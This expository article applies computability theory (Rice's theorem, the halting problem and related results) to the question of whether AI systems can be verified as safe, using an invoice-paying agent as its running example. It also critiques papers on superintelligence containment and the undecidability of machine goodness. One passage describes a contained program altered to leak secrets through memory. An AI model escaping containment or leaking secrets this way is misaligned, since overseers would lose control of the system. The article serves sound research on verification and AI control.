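# Which questions about AI systems can be answered: undecidable goodness and decidable behaviour

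## What does it mean for a question about a program to be decidable?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. An algorithm is a fixed list of mechanical steps that a person or a computer could follow without judgement. The field began in the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can solve some exactly stated mathematical problems. Several of the best-known examples are questions about computer programs, such as whether a given program will ever finish. An AI system is also a computer program, made up of a large table of numbers (the "weights") and the code that does arithmetic with them, so these results are relevant to AI. Several authors have used them, especially Rice's theorem, a general result of 1953 about what programs compute, to argue that no procedure can reliably tell a safe AI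 system from an unsafe one. Others reply that the theorem has little bearing on any particular system. Much of the disagreement depends on a few words with exact meanings, the most important of which is "decidable".

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company pays its bills with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through other software. The agent reads invoices and emails, looks up suppliers and sends instructions to the bank. The company's one rule is that the agent must never send more than 10,000 dollars without approval. Here, the rule means that in every run, the agent sends any single payment above 10,000 dollars only after a manager has entered an approval for that payment in the company's log.

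The agent is a program, meaning a finite text of instructions. Its input is everything that reaches it from outside, including invoices, emails, approvals and the random numbers its language model uses to pick the next word. Counting random numbers as input is standard. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006), a study of which security rules software can enforce, puts user input and the outcomes of random choices together on one "input tape". The same input then always gives the same run. The agent's output is the sequence of payments it sends.

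The function a program computes is a table with every possible input in the left column and the resulting output in the right. The table has infinitely many rows, and some may have no final output, because a program can run forever on some inputs.

Different programs can have the same table. One version of the agent might compare the amount with 10,000 first, while another drafts the whole payment and makes the comparison just before sending it. A third might contain fifty pages of leftover code that never runs. If all three always make the same payments for the same invoices, they compute the same function. Every function that has one program has infinitely many, since a programmer can always add an instruction that does nothing. So a question about payments is a question about the table, whichever program produces it.

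### Three questions about the agent

A yes-or-no question about a family of cases is decidable when one algorithm always halts with the right answer for every case in the family. For one fixed agent, the question "does it ever break the rule?" is trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Decidability only becomes interesting when a single algorithm has to give the right answer for every program it might be given.

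Given any program and any input, does the program break the rule within its first 1,000 steps? This question is decidable because we can answer it by running the program for 1,000 steps and checking the payments. Hamlen and colleagues count such a trial run as an analysis of the program in advance, provided it is sure to end with a yes or a no. The question would still be decidable with a trillion steps, but the run would take longer.

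Next, drop the limits. Does the program ever break the rule, on any input, after any number of steps? The obvious search goes through the inputs one at a time, and it has a flaw: if the program runs forever on the first input, the search never reaches the second. The remedy is to take turns, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes as running the program "in a round-robin fashion". In round 1, run the first input for one step. In round 2, run the first two inputs for two steps each, in round 3 the first three for three steps each, and so on. If the program makes a forbidden payment on input number 40 at step 900, round 900 brings it to light. (It is enough to list the finite inputs, shortest first, because by the time of any violation the program has read only a finite amount.)

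This search finds a violation if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and no one watching it can tell that there is no violation to find. A question of this kind is semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure confirms every true "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no".

The opposite question is whether the program never breaks the rule. The same search can show that the answer is "no" by finding one bad payment, but it can't show that the answer is "yes", even after a million years without one. Such a question is refutable (the textbook word is co-semi-decidable), which means that some procedure confirms every true "no" in finite time, but a "yes" may stay unconfirmed forever. Many security rules raise questions of this kind. Hamlen and colleagues use the rule that a program must never write to cells 0 to 511 of its memory, which in their example stand for the part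 of a hard disk that starts the computer. It is easy to check one finite run against such a rule by looking through its record for a forbidden event. Checking the program itself is difficult because "never" covers every run on every input.

A question that is both semi-decidable and refutable is decidable, because we can alternate between the two searches and one of them must end. For the invoice rule, we already have a search that catches every program that breaks it. To decide the question, we would also need a search that eventually confirms every program that follows the rule, and a short proof shows that no such search exists.

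### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. It is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait, but it is not decidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual argument. Suppose there were a decider for the halting problem, a procedure that always returns the right answer. A program is a text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself. One could then write a program *q* that takes any program *p* as input and uses the decider to find out whether *p* halts when given its own text. If the decider returns "yes", *q* goes into an endless loop. If it returns "no", *q* halts at once. When *q* is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so there is no such decider.

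Hamkins and Nenu give the same argument for the question of whether a program ever prints the symbol 0, and an unapproved payment of 20,000 dollars can replace the 0. This time *q* uses a supposed decider for rule-breaking to check whether *p*, given its own text, would make an unapproved payment above the limit. If the result is yes, *q* stops without paying anybody. Otherwise *q* immediately sends 20,000 dollars without approval. Given its own text, *q* would break the rule if and only if it did not, so the decider cannot exist.

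That argument concerns one given input, while the invoice question was about all inputs, but the general question is no easier. We can wrap any program in an outer program that ignores its invoices and always runs the inner program on the same fixed input. The outer program breaks the rule on some input exactly when the inner program breaks it on that fixed input. A decider for the general question would therefore also decide the single-input question, which is impossible. So neither "does it ever break the rule?" nor "does it never break the rule?" is decidable, though the first is semi-decidable and the second is refutable.

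In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) proved that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. This theorem is more useful here than the halting result, because "does it ever print 0?" is nearly the same as the invoice question. Textbooks usually credit the halting result to the same paper, but, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, the word "halt" does not occur in it, and Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. The self-referential argument for halting appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

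Turing also argued that his machines can compute anything a person could compute by following rules with pencil and paper. This claim, now known as the Church–Turing thesis, lets us conclude that if no Turing machine can do something, no algorithm can. It is not a theorem, but mathematicians generally accept it, partly because all the serious definitions of computation proposed in the 1930s turned out to be equivalent.

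Although halting is undecidable in general, we can still prove whether some programs halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem (the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2) and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries no mathematician could tell whether this program halts. Then Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which means that it never does. The undecidability of halting didn't prevent that proof, because Wiles only had to deal with one program. Software tools can also handle many programs. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer points out that existing tools give reliable answers about termination for very large classes of programs, especially when programmers supply hints about their loops (Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*).

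### Sound, complete and tractable

A tool of this kind is a verifier, a procedure that takes a system and a specification (an exact statement of what the system must or must not do) and returns a verdict on whether the system meets the specification. A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification, and complete if it passes every system that meets it. It is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, like n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies all three properties to AI systems, measuring size by the number of weights.

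Any one of them is easy to lose:

- Pass every agent. This verifier is instant and complete, but it is not sound.
- Reject every agent. This one is instant and sound, but it is not complete.
- For agents that read a file of exactly 300 binary digits and then always stop, run the agent on every possible file. This is sound and complete, but not tractable. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ such files, and at a billion files a second the job would take more than 10⁷³ years.

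The first two come from Meyer, who argues that giving up soundness or completeness altogether is easy but useless. Practical verifiers give up a little of one. For example, a verifier might pass an agent only when every payment instruction in its code is directly guarded by a correct check of the amount and the approval. This is sound if those instructions are the agent's only way to reach the bank. But the verifier would not pass an agent that only ever buys postage stamps and therefore has no such check.

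A verifier can decline to pass a system without declaring it bad. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes verifiers that compute loose bounds around everything the network could output. If the bounds satisfy the specification, so does the network. Otherwise, the verifier returns "don't know". Suppose such a verifier establishes that our agent's unapproved payments always stay below 12,000 dollars. This bound is correct but useless, because it doesn't settle whether any unapproved payment exceeds 10,000 dollars.

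Whether an analyzer's mistake makes it unsound or incomplete depends on what the program is supposed to do. Meyer gives the example of an analyzer that wrongly reports that a program never stops. If the program is a calculation that is supposed to finish, the analyzer has raised a false alarm about a good program, so it is incomplete. If the program controls a factory and is supposed to keep running, the analyzer has passed a bad program, so it is unsound. Meyer adds that soundness generally deserves priority, because a missed violation does more damage than a false alarm, but that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

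### Undecidable, too slow, or not yet a question

A claim that a question about AI cannot be answered may rest on any of three obstacles, each of which needs a different remedy.

No algorithm can answer "does this program ever break the invoice rule?" correctly for every program, and faster computers don't change that. Narrowing the family of programs can make the question decidable, as it does for agents that read 300 binary digits and then stop.

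The question is decidable, but trying every file takes far too long. A cleverer method or a more convenient design of agent might make the question feasible to answer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, distinguishes this slowness from undecidability. The safety of one fixed finite system is, in the worst case, "decidable but computationally intractable", and the paper uses "unverifiability" for both obstacles. Agarwal's definition of tractability does not separate them, since a verifier fails it either by taking exponential time or by never finishing. Agarwal's own example of an intractable verifier tests every rational number between 0 and 1, which would take forever. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which meaning of "intractable" is intended. Results about slowness also usually concern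 the worst case and, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges, do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

Sometimes nobody has stated the question exactly. Even the invoice rule has gaps. Two payments of 6,000 dollars to the same supplier on the same afternoon comply with the rule as worded, though the company would probably object. It is also unclear whether an approval counts if someone else typed it using the manager's password. These gaps come from the wording rather than from any theorem, and no algorithm can help until people decide what they want, which is far harder for a word like "good" than for a payment limit. Stating the question exactly does not remove the other obstacles. The company could close the first gap by limiting the total paid to each supplier per day, but the new rule would still be undecidable over all programs.

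## What does Rice's theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that any question about what programs compute is undecidable unless the answer is the same for every program. The halting problem and the invoice rule are both undecidable for this reason. Rice published the proof in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953).

### The statement

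A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on a program's table of inputs and outputs. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no non-trivial semantic property is decidable over all programs.

*Rice's Theorem*, by the Open Logic Project, states the theorem in terms of sets. Let C be any set of computable functions, where a function may be undefined on inputs that make its program run forever. Let A be the set of all programs that compute a function in C. If A is decidable, then C is either empty or the set of all computable functions. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs 17, whether it ever outputs an even number, or whether it gives the same output for every input.

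The invoice rule fits this pattern if the right-hand column of the table records any payments the agent sends, whether or not the run ends. The textbook version records only the final output, so if an agent sends 20,000 dollars and then runs forever, that row stays blank even though the money has left the account. The proof below also works for the changed table, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends results of this kind to actions a program takes while still running.

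### The proof

The earlier argument about the invoice rule used a program that consults a decider about itself. Another argument, which generalises more easily, starts from the fact that halting is undecidable and shows that a decider for the rule would also decide halting.

Suppose we had a decider for the question "does this agent ever break the rule?" and wanted to know whether some program M halts on some input w. We write a new agent, B, that ignores its invoices and simulates M on w inside its own memory, where M cannot access the bank. If the simulation ends, B sends 20,000 dollars without approval. We then give the text of B to the decider.

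If M halts on w, B reaches the payment and breaks the rule, whatever invoices it receives. If M runs forever on w, B never gets past the simulation, so it sends nothing and never breaks the rule. B therefore breaks the rule exactly when M halts on w, so a decider for the rule would also decide halting. No algorithm decides halting, so the decider for the rule cannot exist. The proof requires writing B but not running it, and writing it always takes a finite time because its text consists of M, w and a few extra lines.

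Almost the same argument works if we replace payments with any non-trivial semantic property P. We can assume that the idle program, which runs forever on every input and never outputs anything, lacks P. (If it has P, we use the opposite property instead, since swapping the answers of a decider for one gives a decider for the other.) Because P is non-trivial, some program G has it. Given M and w, we write a program T that takes an input x and simulates M on w. If the simulation ends, T runs G on x and returns the result.

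- If M halts on w, T gives the same output as G for every x. It has the same table as G, so it has P.
- If M runs forever on w, T never outputs anything. It has the same table as the idle program, so it lacks P.

A decider for P, applied to T, would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which no program can do for every M and w. In the invoice case, P is "breaks the rule", and G is an agent that immediately sends 20,000 dollars.

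Rice's theorem is beyond doubt. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) proves it using equations in whole numbers, and notes that a version already exists in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

### What becomes decidable when a condition goes

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs that may run forever, when the property is semantic and the answer must be correct in every case. If we relax any one of these conditions, some questions become decidable.

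The proof concerns arbitrary programs, and it only works if the family of agents under examination includes B, an agent that can simulate any other program before it acts. Suppose the company only buys agents that follow one template: read the amount on the invoice, pay it if it is at most L dollars, and otherwise pay only after a manager approves. The agents differ only in the number L. There are infinitely many of them, but each one obeys the rule exactly when L is at most 10,000, so we can check any of them by reading L. A family can also consist of a single program. Rice added to the theorem that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which restates the theorem for "intelligent moral machines", repeats the caution.

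The proof also uses the fact that P is semantic, in the step where T has P because it has the same table as G. The theorem therefore does not cover questions about a program's text. The Open Logic Project gives two examples, whether a program has more than 150 symbols and whether it contains a "while" statement, and an algorithm can answer both by reading the program. Some questions about how a program runs are just as easy. We can find out whether an agent halts within five steps on its first invoice by running it for five steps. This is not a semantic question, because adding a few instructions that do nothing can change the answer without changing the table.

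Some non-semantic questions are also undecidable. One example is whether the fifty pages of leftover code in the earlier version of the agent ever run. This is not a semantic question, since a programmer could delete dead code without changing any payment. But it is undecidable, because we can put a simulation of M on w just before the leftover code, which then runs exactly when M halts on w. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* likewise says that some questions about a program's actions are decidable and others are undecidable, and that Rice's theorem doesn't directly settle either kind.

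Rice's theorem also assumes that the verifier must give an exact yes or no in every case. A verifier that may also return "don't know" can be sound and always halt. Programmers use such verifiers every day. These are type checkers, which reject a program that might, for example, try to multiply a number by a name. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of methods for proving programs correct, gives the standard example of a harmless program being rejected. A function that applies its argument to itself need not go wrong, but common type systems reject it anyway. Some engineers instead argue for analyses that are only mostly sound. Rice's theorem does not establish how often a sound verifier must return "don't know", which could be almost always or almost never for the agents that people actually write.

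Finally, suppose every program in the family is total, meaning that it halts with an output on every input. The proof fails here because T is not total when M runs forever. The theorem's conclusion is also false for such a family. For example, whether an agent sends more than 10,000 dollars on its first invoice is a non-trivial semantic question, and we can answer it for any total agent by running it on that invoice and waiting. But no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program is total, because totality is itself a non-trivial semantic property. A company that wants total agents has to build them that way, for instance with a timer that shuts every run down after an hour.

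### Which answers a search can confirm

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must always answer, not to searches that may go on forever. Such a search can confirm that an agent breaks the rule by finding the bad payment, so Rice overstated the theorem when he said that no general method obtains any information from a program about the set of numbers it lists. The Rice–Shapiro theorem identifies the semantic properties that such a search can confirm.

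A key is a finite set of rows from an input-output table. A semantic property is semi-decidable exactly when some program can list keys, possibly infinitely many, such that a program has the property if and only if its table contains at least one of them. For "breaks the rule", each key is a single row whose input contains no approval and whose output contains a payment above 10,000 dollars.

A property given by a list of keys is semi-decidable, because we can run the program on all inputs in turns, as before, while the list grows, and stop when the finished rows include a key. Rice proved this in 1953 (for sets of numbers rather than tables) and conjectured that there are no other semi-decidable properties. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) credits the full theorem to a 1956 paper by Norman Shapiro.

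Proving the converse takes two steps, and both reuse the trick with M and w. We assume in each step that some search confirms the property whenever it holds.

*Adding rows never destroys the property.* Suppose F has the property but G, which has every row of F and some more, lacks it. Write a program that, for each input, runs F while simulating M on w, and switches to G if the simulation ends. It returns whichever output arrives first. The two outputs can't conflict, because G agrees with F wherever F has an output. If M never halts, the new program has F's table and so has the property. If M halts, it has G's table and lacks the property. Our search would therefore confirm that M never halts whenever that is true. We can already confirm that a program halts by running it, so the two searches together would decide the halting problem.

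*Finitely many rows are enough to have the property.* Suppose F has it but no finite part of F's table does. Write a program that, on input number n, simulates M on w for n steps. If M is still running, the program copies F's output, and if M has halted, it deliberately runs forever. When M never halts, the result is the whole of F's table. When M halts at step 5,000, only rows before number 5,000 can remain, and that finite table lacks the property. Again the search would confirm that M never halts. (To list the keys, run the search on every finite table in turns and write down the ones it confirms.)

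This theorem shows why no search can confirm that an agent obeys the rule. The idle agent, which runs forever and pays nobody, obeys the rule, so if such a search existed, the idle agent's table would have to contain a key. That table is empty, so the key would have to be empty too. But every table contains the empty key, so every agent would obey the rule, including the one that breaks it by sending 20,000 dollars straight away.

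Some questions have no search that confirms every yes and none that confirms every no. One example is "does the agent pay every approved invoice?" No finite record of correct payments can guarantee a yes, because the agent might run forever on the next invoice. Nor can a search confirm every no. An idle agent fails to pay, but its record is empty, and every agent's record starts empty. If an empty record were enough to prove failure, every agent would fail, including those that have not paid yet but might still do so.

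Rice's theorem now follows. If a property is decidable, then both it and its opposite are semi-decidable. One of the two holds for the idle program, so the empty table is a key for that one, which therefore holds for every program. This makes the property trivial. Rice's own proof used the largest possible set, the set of all whole numbers, instead of the empty one. Every non-trivial semi-decidable class of sets must contain this set. A class and its complement cannot both contain it, so if the class is non-trivial, they cannot both be semi-decidable.

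Every sound verifier for the invoice rule fails to pass infinitely many agents that obey it. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those by hand, and the verifier would then pass every agent that obeys the rule, which is impossible. So we can keep improving a verifier without ever completing it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves similar limits for gatekeepers that may abstain.

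### Programs that always halt

Many practical systems are total by design, and for them Rice's theorem in its plain form is false. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem takes its place. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) traces it to a 1957 proof by Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield and to later, independent work by Grigori Tseitin (also spelled Ceitin).

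Suppose an algorithm correctly decides a semantic property for every total program, though it may do anything when given a program that is not total. Then for every total program F there is a number n such that every total program with the same outputs as F on the first n inputs gets the same verdict as F. Each verdict therefore depends on only finitely many input-output pairs. As Hoyrup and Rojas explain in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (2014), such an algorithm gains nothing from having the program's text beyond the ability to run the program and look at its outputs.

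"Obeys the rule on these 500 inputs" passes this test. Let n be the position of the last of the 500 in the list of all inputs. Two agents with the same outputs up to position n must get the same verdict. We can decide the question by running the agent on each of the 500 inputs.

Finitely many inputs can't establish that an agent obeys the rule on all inputs. Suppose a total agent obeys the rule, and the verdict on it depends only on what it does on the first n inputs. A second total agent could copy it on those inputs, then send 20,000 dollars without approval on the next input that contains no approval. The second agent would get the same verdict even though it breaks the rule. This argument needs infinitely many inputs, because otherwise n could cover them all.

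The general proof turns the decider against itself. Assume that F has the property but that, however large n is, some total program agrees with F on the first n inputs and lacks it. Write a program S that can read its own text. On input number n, S runs the decider on S for n steps, and as long as there is no "yes", it gives the same output as F. If the decider returns "yes" after, say, 900 steps, S looks for a program that agrees with F on the first 900 inputs and lacks the property, and from then on it copies that program. So a "yes" is wrong, because S ends up with the table of a program that lacks the property. A "no" is wrong too, because then S has F's table. And silence is not allowed, since S would again have F's table and would be total. (The full proof has an extra step to make sure that S can find a suitable program to copy.)

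Rice's 1953 paper shows that restricting attention to total programs does not help with questions about which numbers a program lists, regardless of when each appears. Whether an agent ever pays a certain supplier is a question of this kind. Even if the agent finishes processing each invoice, its first payment to that supplier could come after any number of invoices, so no finite part of the record can establish that it never pays them. Rice's result does not contradict the discussion above, because whether the agent pays that supplier on invoice number 5 is a different kind of question, which concerns only one row of the table.

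### Programs in a restricted language

An agent might be written in a language that guarantees more than halting. In a LOOP language, the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop starts, so no program can run forever. Such programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include most of ordinary arithmetic.

The invoice rule remains undecidable even for programs that always halt. Consider an agent that, on input number n, simulates M on w for n steps, sends 20,000 dollars without approval if M has halted by then, and otherwise sends nothing. This agent always halts, and it can be written as a LOOP program because the number of steps is fixed before the simulation starts. If the rule covers only runs without an approval, the agent breaks it on some input exactly when M halts on w. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*,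 similarly proved that even for primitive recursive programs, "does it ever output 0?" is only semi-decidable and "does it always output 0?" is only refutable.

Only finitely many LOOP programs have at most 800 characters, so there is a number N such that every one of them that ever breaks the rule does so within the first N inputs. Anyone who knew N could find out whether any given one of these programs ever breaks the rule by testing it on those inputs. But no algorithm can calculate N from the maximum program length, because it would then settle the question for every LOOP program, and that question is undecidable.

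We can learn something from the text of a LOOP program that we can't learn from its outputs. Matos had conjectured that reading the program is no more useful than running it, but Matos's *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem* (2015) reproduces a counterexample by Hoyrup. It uses the length of the shortest LOOP program whose outputs begin with a given finite sequence. We can calculate this length by trying LOOP programs in order of size, since each of them halts. The property to check is whether, for every n, some LOOP program of length at most n gives the same first n outputs as the program in question.

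If the program has 800 characters, it is itself short enough for every n from 800 upwards, so we only need to check the values below 800, even though the question covers infinitely many. The question is therefore decidable from the program's text but not from its outputs alone. However many outputs we have seen, the next one could be a number that no sufficiently short program produces at that point, which would make the answer "no".

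Hoyrup proved that, for classes like this one, every semi-decidable property is a combination of tests for particular outputs on finitely many inputs and compressibility tests, which check how short a program can reproduce the beginning of the table. The result also covers functions computable in polynomial time. For total programs in general, Hoyrup and Rojas found that the useful extra information in a program's text amounts to an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the same function. That limit never helps to decide a property, but it can help to confirm one, as Richard Friedberg had shown with an example in 1958. These results don't help the company much, because it wants to know about payments rather than the compressibility of its agent's outputs.

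The table below shows whether several questions about the agent are decidable when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Questions marked "semi-decidable" or "refutable" are not decidable.

| Question about the agent | Over all programs | Over total programs |
|---|---|---|
| Does its text have more than 150 symbols? | decidable | decidable |
| Does it halt within five steps on its first invoice? | decidable | decidable |
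| Does it obey the rule on these 500 inputs? | refutable | decidable |
| Does it ever break the rule? | semi-decidable | semi-decidable |
| Does it obey the rule on all inputs? | refutable | refutable |
| Does it pay every approved invoice? | neither semi-decidable nor refutable | refutable |

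## Has it been proved that no algorithm can tell a good AI from a bad one?

Yes, if "good" has an exact definition and the algorithm must give the right answer for every possible program. Several papers try to prove this for AI agents in particular. One of the proofs needs correcting, and another paper argues that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to goodness.

### Good histories

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) sets up the problem very generally. An agent and its surroundings take turns. In each cycle the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which is the next input from its sensors or other channels. A history is the record of any number of complete cycles. The agent's policy is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. One of the actions can be to do nothing, so the agent can still wait.

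The standard of behaviour is a set G of histories, the "Good" ones. For our invoice agent, the percepts are invoices and approvals, the actions are payments or doing nothing, and a history is Good if every payment above 10,000 dollars comes after an approval for it. Jilk's theorem has two conditions:

- G is non-trivial, meaning that it contains some histories but not all.
- G is viable, meaning that the empty history is Good and that, for every Good history and every possible next percept, some action keeps the history Good.

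An agent has property V if, after every Good history, its policy picks an action that keeps the history Good whatever percept follows. According to the theorem, when G is non-trivial and viable, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it has V.

The proof shows that V is non-trivial by describing one policy that has it and one that lacks it. The good policy always picks an action that keeps the history Good. To construct the bad policy, the proof takes any history outside G, finds the last point where it was still Good, and has the policy choose the action that came next. V is also a semantic property, because it depends only on which action follows which history, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. Jilk calls the result "unsurprising" and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had mentioned it in passing without a proof.

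### Two gaps in the proof

The bad policy causes no trouble. The good one does, because viability doesn't guarantee that any program can follow it.

One gap is that the right action may depend on a percept that arrives only after the agent has acted, since viability requires a Good action for each next percept. Suppose a payment is Good only if it equals the amount on the next invoice to arrive. This G is viable, because there is a right payment for every invoice, and it is clearly non-trivial. But whatever the agent pays, the next invoice may be for a different amount, so no agent has V. An algorithm that always prints "no" therefore correctly decides whether an agent has V, and the theorem as Jilk states it is false for this G.

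The other gap is that the good policy may not be computable, and Rice's theorem covers only functions that programs can compute. Suppose that in cycle n the only Good action is "approve" if the nth program in a list of all programs eventually halts when run without input, and "reject" if it doesn't. A Good action always exists, and the percepts don't affect which action it is. But an agent that always chose it would solve the halting problem, so no such agent exists, and "no" is again the right answer for every agent.

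Two further assumptions, which Jilk defines but does not use in the theorem, close both gaps. One is that G is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell whether any given history is Good. The other is that G is "consequence-independent", meaning that the last percept in a history, which arrives after the agent's last action, never affects whether the history is Good. A program can then find a Good action by trying each action in turn, completing the cycle with an arbitrary percept, and checking whether the resulting history is in G. Viability ensures that some action passes the check, and consequence-independence ensures that the same action would pass with any other percept. This program has V, and the rest of the proof works.

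The invoice rule satisfies both assumptions. We can check a finite record by reading it, and an approval that arrives after the payment is too late to count.

The weaker assumption that at least one program has V is also enough. If a rule only forbids things, a program that does nothing will normally qualify, even if G is undecidable. Jilk raises the problem that G itself may become undecidable once it has to cover whether the agent may build a successor, but an agent that never builds anything would still comply. If a rule imposes duties, however, there may be no program that can fulfil them, in which case the question is decidable only because every agent fails.

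V also requires the agent to return an action in every cycle, so an agent that gets stuck lacks V whatever G contains. Part of the difficulty is therefore the original halting problem. If we consider only agents that are sure to act in every cycle, the theorem can fail. For example, if G forbids only one particular action in cycle 1, we can check any of these agents by running it for one cycle. The theorem still holds for the invoice rule, for the same reason that the rule is undecidable even over programs that always halt.

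Jilk concludes that researchers should stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about general AI. The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion. Jilk acknowledges that it doesn't rule out a proof by hand about one particular agent. Much of Jilk's case rests on separate arguments about whether any G can capture the outcomes people care about.

### A program that does harm if another program halts

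In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They assume that harm has an exact definition and that a routine, HarmHumans, harms people and then ends. Their program HaltHarm takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then calls HarmHumans. Like agent B in the proof of Rice's theorem, HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms people.

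A containment controller, as they define it, must allow a run if and only if it would do no harm. Deciding this requires answering the same undecidable question, so no algorithm can be such a controller.

"Contained" is used in an unusual sense here, since the controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked every run would prevent all harm but wouldn't meet this definition. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter but not complete isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues object to complete isolation because it would forgo the system's benefits.

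To connect the theorem to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes HarmHumans. These assumptions don't make the behaviour of every such program undecidable. No algorithm can tell for every input whether the program HaltHarm will do harm. But another program could simulate any Turing machine it receives, print the result and never call HarmHumans. If calling HarmHumans is the only way to do harm, this program is harmless on every input, although it can carry out the same computations as HaltHarm.

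The paper also argues from Rice's theorem that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". It states the theorem as saying that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. That is too broad, because the theorem covers only semantic properties, and whether superintelligence is one depends on the definition. If superintelligence means answering a fixed list of 1,000 questions correctly within an hour each, we can test any program by giving it the exam. Rice's theorem does apply if the definition instead requires the right answer to every one of infinitely many questions, however long that takes.

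### The engineer and the railway switch

Seven years earlier, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had used the halting problem to argue against the idea that programmers could make weapons moral by building the laws of war into them. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch. The software may be harmless, or it may send a trolley towards a group of workers on a certain date or after a certain signal. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must hold her in custody while it checks it. The robot must eventually release her if the software is harmless, and keep her in custody if it is not.

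One choice is right, the robot has all the information it needs, and nothing happens by chance, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every program the engineer might have written. A robot that alternated among all the inputs would catch every dangerous program, but it would hold some innocent engineers forever.

Jilk's theorem is about whether we can inspect a machine, whereas Englert and colleagues' theorem is about a machine that must itself inspect software. It shows that no machine can always act rightly if its duties include judging arbitrary software. The result does not apply to a robot that only sweeps floors, because it has no such duty. Englert and colleagues make no claim about human inspectors, so the result does not show that people would do better.

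They do discuss how often the problem would arise. The hard cases may be rare and artificial, but "rare" is hard to define, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion of hard ones depends on how we write programs down. This is a problem for Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate. Undecidability doesn't imply any particular error rate, and a verifier that may return "don't know" need never make an error.

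### Does goodness depend on how a machine computes?

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Fox argues that Rice's theorem is the wrong tool for these questions. Fox calls any set of programs a "trait", so the trait of being moral is the set of all moral programs. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, and Fox suspects that the traits people most want in an AI are "syntactic". A trait is syntactic if one program can have it while another program with the same input-output table lacks it.

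For morality, Fox imagines a driverless bus carrying schoolchildren. It has less than a second to choose between going over a bluff, hitting a cyclist, and colliding with a car full of elderly people. Suppose one program finds the best choice in a tenth of a second and another finds the same choice in a minute. They have the same table, but the bus with the slower program goes over the bluff. Fox conjectures that every moral machine must keep within some time limit. A trait that includes a time limit can't be semantic unless it is trivial, since every program has slower versions that compute the same function.

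Fox's other main example is a contained machine, which must not leak secrets. A programmer could modify a contained program so that it writes a secret into memory, erases it and then runs as before. The outputs don't change, but anyone who can watch the memory can now read the secret. So whether a machine is contained also depends on how it computes. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to treat containment as semantic, and that it remains open whether an algorithm could recognise contained or moral machines.

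In a more recent version of the argument from Rice's theorem, Gumbau Mezquita says that "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". That contrast leaves out running time, which is part of what a system does in the ordinary sense but doesn't appear in the table of inputs and outputs.

Fox is right that citing Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question. But many syntactic traits are undecidable too, as Fox points out, and for some definitions of "moral" and "contained" we can prove undecidability directly.

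Fox offers a test for undecidable syntactic traits. A program is safely inside a trait if every program with the same table also has the trait. Fox proves that a syntactic trait is undecidable if at least one program is safely inside it and only finitely many programs with the trait are not. The test doesn't apply to either example. No program is safely inside a trait with a time limit, because every program has equivalents that are too slow. No program is safely inside the set of contained machines, because Fox's construction turns any contained machine into an equivalent that leaks.

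A more useful method reuses the trick from the proof of Rice's theorem. A trait is undecidable if, for any program M and input w, we can write a program that has the trait exactly when M runs forever on w.

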